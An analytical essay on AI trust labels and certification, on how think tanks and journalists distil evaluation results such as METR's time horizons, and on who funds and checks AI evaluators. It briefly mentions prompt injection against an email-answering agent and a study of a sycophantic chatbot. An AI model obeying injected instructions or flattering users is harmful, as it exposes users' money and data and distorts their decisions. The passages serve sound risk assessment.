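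Mozilla's comparison could only show that two of a company's statements disagreed, whereas Fowler looked at the data that apps sent. Both results suggest that a standard form does little to make answers accurate if nobody checks them. The form may even make inaccurate answers more believable, because a label in Apple's own design looks as if Apple has verified it.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI developers racing each other may misrepresent their systems' performance or overstate their commitment to responsible AI, and that outsiders have too little access to catch them. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

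An outside certifier solves this problem only if it actually checks, and TRUSTe failed to do so for its privacy seals. A label should therefore state whether its information comes from the company, from documents an auditor read, or from tests an auditor ran.

### Whether labels improve judgement or only raise trust

A label helps people if it leads to calibrated trust, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) also treats as the aim of explaining AI to users. Most experiments with AI labels cannot show whether this happens, because they use imaginary systems, which have no actual capability to compare people's trust with.

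Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample representative of the population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the Digital Trust Label, then rated the same systems again, assuming they had earned the label.

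| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 | 0.51 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 | 0.47 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 | 0.49 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 | 0.27 |

The last column divides the average change in trust by its standard deviation, which measures how much the change varied from person to person. On this scale, trust rose about equally in both settings, so the evidence that labels matter more when the stakes are high is weaker than it looks in points.

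The study also had no group that rated the systems twice without a label. Some participants may have raised their second rating because they could guess what the researchers expected. Although 81 percent preferred an AI with a label, only 55 percent agreed that this label addressed their concerns. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the first problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Their main example was a fictional system called MyJob, which decides which job applicants get an interview. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among those who saw a label.

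| Participants in the experiment | Label | Belief that the AI is competent | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Simple seal | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 232 | Simple seal | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 232 | Seal listing seven requirements | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 846 | Seal listing seven requirements | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The largest experiment used a representative British sample and found the smallest effects. The two smaller experiments recruited mostly young, educated people through social media. In the largest experiment, the effect was similar for high-stakes systems and for music or television recommendations, which fits the standardised figures from Switzerland.

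The longer of the two seals listed requirements from an EU expert group, such as fairness, but gave no test results. It still raised belief in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple seal did. De Almeida and colleagues conclude that comprehensive labels help to build trust. But a dishonest company could print the same list, presumably with the same effect.

In their largest experiment, a certificate for one system also lowered people's ratings of another. People who had rated a labelled system and then an unlabelled one gave the second 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was lower by a similar amount. A small developer that cannot afford an audit could therefore lose customers even though nobody has found anything wrong with its product.

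In that experiment, the uncertified systems came with a statement that they had no certificate, which real products rarely carry. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested what people assume when a label is missing. Pfeuffer showed 100 German-speaking adults fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a randomly assigned red, yellow or green light for how well they met seven EU criteria.

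Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose from red to yellow to green. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly in both directions. Products with no light got about the same ratings as those with a yellow one. If such labels were voluntary, the maker of a product that would get a red light could get better ratings by leaving the label off. Pfeuffer therefore argues that graded labels should be compulsory.

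The lights did not change people's opinions of the brands, even though people had seen each brand next to a product and its light. The data were about 25 times more likely if the lights had no effect on these opinions than if they had an effect. But each brand appeared with only one product, and people might judge a company differently after seeing red lights on several of its products.

These participants could tell the colours apart and responded sensibly to them, which a useful label requires. But a green light gave no information about the product, so the people who followed it were no better at choosing a fridge.

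*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals based on formal verification (a mathematical check of a system's behaviour), although these were the seals they understood least.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a 2020 study that might explain part of the disagreement. The study suggested a "tipping point", with labels raising trust in less trustworthy systems but adding nothing above a certain level. If that is right, a certifier's mistakes are especially harmful, because an undeserved label would raise trust most in the least trustworthy products.

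### When the system or the label is wrong

Wischnewski also led a 2026 experiment that did vary the AI's quality. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the consulting company OwnYourAI, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Some people used a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and some systems of each kind carried a certificate.

Before using the system, people trusted certified versions more than uncertified ones (an average of 3.53 versus 3.19) and were slightly less watchful. After they used it, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust further.

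OwnYourAI also reports a more useful effect of the certificate. People with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. But calibrated trust also requires people to reject wrong advice, and the summary mentions no improvement in that. Unlike buyers of credence goods, people in this task could also learn from experience.

The market experiment with simulated AI systems is better evidence that a label can improve choices, because accuracy labels helped people earn more unless nearly all the systems were bad. Those labels showed a measured accuracy level, while the certificates in most other studies indicated only that experts had approved the system.

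People may not notice when a label is wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied labels that mark images as made by AI, which differ from certificates but raise the same question of whether people notice errors. Participants relied on the labels to decide whether news posts were true, even when the labels were wrong. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67 percent still said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, compared with 72 percent in the group with wrong labels. The question may have prompted some of them to say yes, but the small difference suggests that public complaints would be a poor way to find wrong labels.

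Warnings can change what people think of a system without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Each person saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

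The plain notice had no measurable effect. Both warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective, and the stronger one slightly lowered their opinion of its answers, by 0.14 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood and cared for as before, and the warnings had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. These people were talking to a real chatbot about their own lives, so the result is a good reason to doubt studies that only ask how much people would trust an imaginary one.

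### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think existing marks check too little of what matters. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns how a company works, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results in real use that an outsider can verify. They want AI to be judged the way buyers judge a car, by safety tests and the model's record on the road as well as by the maker's good procedures.

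They argue that careful companies currently get little reward. In a survey they cite of 56 people in venture capital, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more does not solve this, because a company that describes its system's weaknesses helps competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, which it could avoid by keeping quiet.

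The proposed certificate would cover systems in use, including the people and procedures around them, and would have several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that the system benefits people. The proposal is modeled on LEED, the green building scheme, which awards partial credit in several areas and has four levels.

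The Digital Trust Council published the paper, and one of the paper's 17 authors is affiliated with the Council. The paper endorses no particular scheme, but it is best read as a proposal from people who favour certification, and it does not include a trial of the idea.

Outcomes are easiest to measure when a system has one job. Suppose a certifier wants to know whether a mathematics app improves test scores by at least a tenth of a standard deviation. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, a trial needs this many pupils in each group:

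2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The trial would therefore need about 3,140 pupils, half of them without the app, and more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils. That is expensive but possible. Showing that an update had halved a chatbot's dangerous answers from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000 would require checking about 470,000 answers from each version.

A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to certify. People use the same product for help with homework, tax, medical worries and loneliness, and each use would need its own trial. The result also depends on what people would otherwise have done. A mediocre medical chatbot might benefit someone who cannot see a doctor but harm someone who would otherwise have seen one. Even with good figures for every use, a certifier would have to decide how much help with tax makes up for bad advice about medicines. The AI Safety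 Index shows how much such weights can change a grade.

Another difficulty is that testing takes time. A trial of a homework tool might take a school year, and the tested version might no longer exist by the time the certifier had an answer.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues respond to doubts about feasibility by arguing that AI companies already produce much of the evidence, including tests before release, monitoring logs and incident records. But most of this evidence concerns processes and model outputs, and they consider such evidence inadequate. The lowest tier would therefore look much like existing certificates, and many companies might stop there. Higher tiers are meant to measure benefit, but the metrics for this are immature, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit.

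Rewarding benefit can also distort behaviour. A tutoring company whose certificate depended on test scores would have an incentive to recruit pupils who were likely to improve anyway, much as some heart surgeons avoided the sickest patients. A certifier could limit this by choosing the participants itself.

The proposal makes most sense for one use in one setting, such as a tool that helps hospital staff decide which patients to see first. The hospital can record waiting times and missed emergencies, compare wards with and without the tool, and ask patients what they count as a benefit. A certificate for that use would not cover the same underlying model in a homework app. For general-purpose chatbots, separate certificates for narrow claims are more realistic than one certificate for doing good.

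Papakonstantinou and colleagues also accept that buyers may care more about price and convenience than about certificates. They propose building certificates into purchasing rules, insurance and investment decisions, and they point to a pilot for outside verifiers that Connecticut created in June 2026. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, spread without a law requiring it because business customers started asking suppliers for it.

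### What to put on a label

A label that shows only that a product passed doesn't distinguish one that barely qualified from one that did far better. If a product has no label, people can't tell whether it failed or never applied. Grades solve the first problem, and they solve the second if every product has to carry one. Low grades also reduce trust in bad products, as Pfeuffer's red lights did, whereas a pass mark can do so only when it is missing.

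A single grade would hide important differences, such as the gap between how Google's AI Mode handled suicidal thoughts and how it handled eating disorders. Separate scores can show these differences, but they take longer to read. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Three or four scores with plain names would probably be a reasonable compromise, though none of these experiments compared that design with a single grade.

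Graphical labels are not clearly better than text labels. In a study of privacy and security labels, Pfeuffer (2025) found that text led to higher trust overall, while people found graphical labels easier to process and would pay more for products that carried them. Neither format consistently helped people tell the levels apart.

A certificate for an AI product needs an expiry date, but it should also lapse when the company changes the model or removes a safeguard, unless the certifier repeats the important tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audit findings. If a company released a new model every two months, a three-year certificate would cover 18 models, and an initial audit followed by two more would examine at most three of them. Voiding the certificate for every small change would be impractical, so the standard has to define which changes count.

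People in the Swiss interviews wanted to know who had created the label, who awarded it and how the auditors had weighed the criteria. They also feared there would be too many labels, as with organic food, for which one interviewee counted about 20. The label could link to a public register with these details, the full report and whether the certificate is still valid. Few shoppers would follow the link, but a journalist or a school's purchasing officer might.

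The scope belongs on the label itself, because people who never open the report will otherwise assume that it covers everything. For an invented homework app, it might read:

> **Homework Helper, version 4.2, for ages 13 to 17, in English**
> Response to signs of self-harm: A; protection of personal data: B; accuracy of answers: not tested.
> Tested by an outside laboratory in November 2026. Valid until November 2027 or the next change of model.

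A company would probably most like to leave "Not tested" off its label, but that line would keep a parent from taking an A for handling a crisis as assurance that the system gets algebra right.

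## How think tanks, public institutes and journalists turn findings into guidance

Readers of an accurate label may still not know what to do about it. A parent may learn that nobody has tested an app's answers, or a legislator may learn that a model resisted certain attacks, without knowing how that should affect their decisions. Think tanks, public institutes and journalists try to help through distillation, which means reducing a large body of technical findings to what a particular reader needs for a particular decision.

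### From a finding to advice

Suppose a small firm wants an AI agent to answer its email, and asks an adviser which risks matter. The adviser could start from Gray Swan's tracker and work through five steps:

1. Select the findings that bear on the decision. The results on prompt injection matter most here, because any stranger can write to the agent.
2. State the scope and the confidence. Gray Swan tested models, and the product the firm buys may have safeguards that the bare model lacks.
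3. Compare the result with something familiar. Fifteen attacks on the weakest model in the press reports would almost certainly include one that worked, while on one of Google's models the chance was about one in 43.
4. Say what to do. The agent can draft replies, but a person should approve anything that sends money, files or passwords.
5. Date the advice. The figures are from December 2026, and the firm should look again when the product switches to another model.

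The third step, comparing a result with a baseline, is easy to skip. AISI calls baselines essential for interpreting its results, and compares models with experts, novices or other models, depending on the risk. A score of 60 percent on virology questions means little until the reader knows whether specialists score 30 or 90. The choice of baseline also affects how readers see the result, since a score that looks alarming next to a novice's can look modest next to an expert's.

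The fourth step requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which no test supplies. Many technically careful publications stop just before this step.

### The Royal Society's four tests

The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) offers a standard for judging the result. Britain's national academy of sciences wrote it about research data, with a working group that included Onora O'Neill. The group wanted "intelligent openness", which requires information to be:

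- accessible, so that people can find it and get hold of it;
- intelligible to those who want to scrutinise it;
- assessable, so that they can judge how reliable it is and how competent its producers are;
- usable for their own purposes.

METR's study of Anthropic passes the first two tests fairly well, because anyone can read it and its main conclusion is plain. Anthropic's redactions make it only partly assessable, though readers can at least see from METR's table of the missing evidence how much they have to take on trust. The Royal Society accepts limits on openness that protect commercial value, privacy, safety or security, so a redaction is not automatically a failure, but it does weaken what a reader can conclude.

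Publishing more files is a poor substitute for this work. A member of the group wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that large-scale disclosure usually cannot meet the tests, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 percent of research funding. At that rate, a $1 million AI audit would need another $10,000 to $100,000 to make its evidence usable by specialists. The Royal Society says that reaching non-specialists takes far more effort.

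The Royal Society also concedes that most people cannot check specialist evidence, however well it is presented, and have to rely on what they can judge about scientific practice. For an AI finding, that means asking questions such as who ran the test, who paid for it, whether outsiders repeated the analysis, and whether the evaluator has publicly corrected its own mistakes.

### Who writes for whom

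The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February, reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. It is the closest AI equivalent of the assessments by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 governments and international bodies commented on drafts, as did reviewers from companies and civil society, but the writers had the final say over the content.

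The International AI Safety Report is written mainly for policymakers, and most other people will learn about it only through news stories. It makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for so many governments to support the process. Instead, it describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers must resolve themselves: governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The team has published shorter updates between editions because a yearly report on AI quickly becomes outdated.

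AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws mainly on the institute's own tests of more than 30 models over two years. The people who ran the tests also wrote the report, so it has less outside review built in than the international report, but they know the evidence firsthand. It is written for the public as well as officials, and it provides good baselines for understanding the results. For example, it sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, rather than giving only benchmark scores, and reports that models went from completing about one in ten apprentice-level tasks to about half.

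Outsiders cannot fully check such results, because publishing the most dangerous test material would help attackers. This report also makes no policy recommendations. A hospital manager could learn from it that attacks are getting easier to automate, but not which products to buy or which systems to switch off.

Think tanks go further towards helping readers make a decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) summarises state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals for outside checks on AI. Three named staff members wrote it, and a companion post sets out eight conditions that such checks must meet to be effective. It warns early on that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. This is useful to a legislator's aide comparing bills,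 but a parent would get little from it. Think tanks decide for themselves how much outside review to seek, and an explainer like this often gets less than a long research report.

Journalists reach the widest audience. Huo's NPR article *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained the evaluators' work in about 1,800 words. It takes eight minutes to read, while the Fable 5 system card takes five and a half hours. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) covered the same evaluators for readers in California, where lawmakers were considering mandatory audits. Editors review these stories before publication, but usually under time pressure and without a specialist in AI testing.

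### One measurement, from paper to headline

METR's time horizon has been through nearly every stage of this chain. It began in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled professionals on tasks from software and related fields, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

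The 50 percent matters a great deal. In the paper, horizons for 80 percent success were roughly five times shorter, which makes b about 0.86. If the same curve applied to a model with a 40-hour horizon, the model would manage:

- a week's work with 50 percent success;
- a day's work with 80 percent success;
- about 80 minutes' work with 95 percent success.

The last figure is only an illustration, because METR's data are not enough to estimate the top of the curve precisely. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, and its whole suite had fewer than 300 tasks at the time.

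METR plotted the results on a chart that it kept updating, but the horizons of individual models were much less certain than the trend line through them. It first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised this to 5 hours 20 minutes after adding tasks, and raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new set had been timed with people, and the rest used estimated times. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

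The time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was harder to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and did not take the figure literally. By May, METR was warning on the chart's page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend has held up better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore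 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart.

Outsiders could do this work because METR published its data and code, so the measure does well on the Royal Society's third test, but it does worse on the second. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes investors studying the chart for signs of a boom or a slowdown, while optimists cite it as evidence that human-level AI is close and others as evidence of approaching catastrophe. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts had applied a result about software to tasks in general. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, many people took the paper to predict that AI would automate much of the economy within five years.

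METR had given them some encouragement by extending the trend to a one-month horizon around 2030. But it has also tried hard to correct the misreadings, in its January list of limitations and on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| What readers took it to mean | What METR says |
|---|---|
| An agent can work alone for that long | It is the time a person would need, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster |
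| It applies to any kind of work | The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter |
| People can hand over any shorter task | The agent is as likely to fail as to succeed at that length, and some work needs 98 percent success or more |
| It matches an experienced employee | It is closer to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project |
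| It ranks close competitors | A difference of 10 or 20 percent between models means little |

These corrections spread less widely than the chart. Derek Thompson explained the misunderstandings in detail for a general audience, but put most of his explanation behind a paywall.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment and colleagues (2026) also said in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) also used the headline of *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* to add that AI still fails on judgement, which makes it better than many headlines. But neither the headline nor the opening gave a success rate, so a reader could easily take "can now finish" to mean "nearly always finishes".

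Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) was further from the source, drawing on two summaries of an MIT Technology Review article about METR's post. Both Newsroom America and Faisal said the original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper reported seven months, and the faster rate came from later data. The horizon grows 8-fold in a year at the four-month rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

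The two articles are also hard to reconcile on judgement. Faisal wrote that no model cleared the bar, whereas Newsroom America reported that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. It added that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Readers would have to consult METR to learn which account was right.

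For the owner of a small business, a better distillation might be:

> In tests published in November 2026, the best AI agents had about an even chance of finishing software tasks that would take a skilled freelancer a week. They did worse on work that needs judgement. It's worth trying an agent several times on a job of your own and having someone who knows the work check the results.

Trying a task several times is useful because the success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Having a person check the output matters because, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful to someone who reviews its work but a disaster if the output goes straight to customers.

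### How readers react to uncertainty

Writers often leave out numerical ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, some participants read a figure, such as the unemployment rate, on its own, while others read it with a numerical range or a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

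People also interpret the same words differently. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities such phrases conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the phrases brought the answers closer to the intended meaning.

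*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) measured whether people made better decisions, which the previous two studies did not. Across three experiments, participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company and chose each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Those who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw a single temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not help by itself, but advice combined with the uncertainty led to the best decisions.

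That result supports keeping the second and fourth steps of distillation together. A journalist reporting METR's Anthropic study could write "about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising", which adds nine words to the bare figure and probably reduces trust only slightly. A school advised to supervise a chatbot could also be told how often the chatbot failed in tests.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. Participants in the salting game saw many forecasts and learned how each one turned out, which few users of AI advice can do. The ranges for AI can also be much wider than those for unemployment. Some readers who see an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours may conclude that METR knows nothing, when it does know that the model is far ahead of those from a year before. In such cases it may be better to lead with the trend and leave the individual score to specialists.

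AI researchers often give journalists little information about how uncertain their results are. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16 percent of 445 papers on benchmarks used any statistical test. It also criticises developers' charts, which often have unlabelled error bars that show one standard error. A 95 percent confidence interval is nearly twice as wide, so a reader who mistakes the bars for one will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

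### Where guidance goes wrong

An organisation's choice of subjects can bias its guidance. Politico reported in 2023 that the think tank RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Even if everything RAND wrote was accurate, the money could still shift attention towards bioweapons and away from, say, tenant screening. The international report has a similar gap because it covers only general-purpose AI, which leaves out much of the specialised software that makes decisions about people.

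Corporate money raises the opposite worry, that a think tank will go easy on its donors. In 2017 The New York Times reported that New America, which had taken millions of dollars from Google, had parted with a team of researchers after the team's leader praised a European fine on Google. New America denied that Google had anything to do with the split. Outsiders could not settle the matter, which is a drawback of corporate funding even when the think tank is telling the truth.

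Writers also go beyond the evidence in both directions. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The Star reported that sceptics treated this result as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, though it came from one trial of tools that soon changed. In early 2026 METR estimated that AI tools were making developers about 20 percent faster. Writers who still repeat the first result without its date give false reassurance to people worried about their jobs.

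Critics of the time-horizon chart can also overstate their case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of the chart with data from inside AI companies and found the extrapolated horizons at 80 percent success to be 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong argument against using the chart to forecast ordinary work, but it does not support the title's implication that METR's measurements of its own tasks are wrong. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* challenges the measurements more directly, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were too few and too closely connected to METR. Problems with the people timed would affect the horizons more than the trend, unless the bias is larger for longer tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out without more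 data from METR.

Some coverage adds little to what a company has announced. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, accuse the media of amplifying AI companies' claims about their own models. Brennen and colleagues found older evidence for the general pattern in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018): of 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets, nearly 60 percent were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Many recent company claims have been true, but readers still need to know whether the reporter checked them or only repeated them.

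Other guidance is accurate but gives readers nothing to do. An article reporting that evaluators have too little time with new models may worry a parent without helping them choose a homework app. The same article can be useful to a voter if it names the bill that would change this and the date of the vote. Advice can also be impossible to follow, as when Common Sense Media told schools to stop pupils from using a search feature that administrators could not switch off. Writers could catch these problems by showing a draft to a few intended readers and asking what they would do after reading it.

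### Why think tanks take sides

Think tanks can reply that they exist to make judgements. Test results do not settle whether a city should buy hiring software that is slightly unfair but faster than its staff, because the answer depends on how much fairness matters compared with speed. If researchers stay silent on such questions, lawmakers will get most of their advice from companies and their lobbyists. A civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and a think tank devoted to economic growth may read the same evidence and recommend different laws, and a lawmaker can learn from both.

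This defence is sound as long as readers can tell the evidence from the judgement. It covers a think tank that writes "the tool rejected more women, and we think the city should not buy it", but not one that reports only the tests that support its recommendation. A think tank can make its claims easier to trace and check, as O'Neill wanted, by listing its donors beside the advice, linking to the evidence against its position, and stating what finding would change its mind.

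## Who pays the evaluators and who checks them

Readers who can see a think tank's donors and evidence still have to decide whether to believe its experts, and the same is true of every other intermediary. People who cannot judge an AI system probably cannot judge the evaluator who vouches for it either. Hiring someone to check the evaluator raises the same question about the checker, a regress that O'Neill thought had no complete solution.

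Some facts about evaluators are much easier to check than the quality of a model, so the objection is not fatal. A parent who cannot tell whether a chatbot test was any good may still be able to find out whether the chatbot's maker paid for it.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how people who know little about a subject can be justified in believing one expert over another. He assumed they have no time to become experts themselves, and listed five kinds of clue they might use.

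| Clue | What the public can learn about AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| How well the experts answer each other | A little, when a company and an evaluator argue in public |
| Whether other experts agree | Something, if the others gathered their own evidence |
| Credentials, and ratings by qualified people | Very little, because accreditation has barely begun |
| Interests and biases | Often a good deal, since some evaluators publish their funders |
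| Track record | Something, for findings that outsiders can check later |

A novice cannot check most of the claims in an expert's argument, so Goldman suggests watching how experts deal with objections. Someone who answers all of them probably knows more than a rival who answers none. Fluency is a weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are. It is especially weak for AI companies, which can afford good communications staff.

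Agreement is easy to misread. Suppose an evaluator would pass 90 percent of safe models but also 30 percent of unsafe ones. A reader who thinks a model is as likely to be safe as not, and then learns that it passed, should raise the chance that it is safe to:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

If another evaluator with the same error rates tests the model independently and also passes it, the chance rises further:

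0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 90 percent

But if the other evaluator merely repeats the original verdict, the chance stays at 75 percent, however many others do the same. Goldman shows that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the original verdict is right than when it is wrong. A careful reviewer can meet this condition without running a new test. If the reviewer would endorse 95 percent of correct passes but only 60 percent of mistaken ones, an endorsement would raise the chance to about 83 percent.

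Two evaluators who analyse the same figures from a developer can both be wrong for the same reason, so readers need to know where each evaluator's evidence came from.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent experts holds in general. An expert's followers can sometimes tell a novice something about that expert. If a reader doesn't know how reliable METR is, the fact that many competent researchers rely on its work is some evidence in its favour.

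An evaluator's interests are among the easiest clues to use in judging whether to trust it. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, which novices will struggle to notice. Developers have a reason to find their systems safe, but many AI evaluators have a reason to find danger, because they began their work fearing catastrophe and their funding depends partly on other people sharing that fear.

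Goldman thinks a track record may be the best clue. A novice cannot predict an eclipse but can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Some AI findings can be checked in the same way. If an evaluator reports a way around a chatbot's safeguards, other people can try it. A verdict that catastrophe is unlikely is much harder to check. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 0.01 percent. Even if the higher figure is correct, there is a 95 percent chance that no catastrophe will happen for five years, in which case both records will look equally good.

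Goldman found cause for "neither elation nor gloom" in this, while *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up the problem. In any case, few people will look up the contracts and funders behind every rating they read. The clues are more useful to journalists, purchasing officers and regulators, who can check an evaluator once on behalf of many others.

### How evaluators come to depend on AI companies

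Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers of AI, published *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, in which Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" for now. OpenAI offers evaluators the same fee whatever they find, which removes the most direct incentive to please the developer. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator may still believe that future work depends on a favorable report.

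Some evaluators refuse funding from AI companies. METR has not accepted any, and it also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on foundations, individual donors and AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens from developers. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

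| Evaluator | Who pays | How AI companies could still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, AISI and the European AI Office | Withdraw access or free tokens |
| AISI | The UK government | Withdraw early access, or complain to ministers |
| Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute | Funders that include AI companies | Stop funding it, or block its test accounts |
| Gray Swan | Customers that include AI developers | Take their business elsewhere |

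An evaluator that declines payment still depends on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less time with the next model, or none. When OpenAI narrowed Apollo's work, Apollo could explain the limits in public but not restore the access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says that losing its official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. Losing access would do much more harm to an evaluator whose main work is testing unreleased models.

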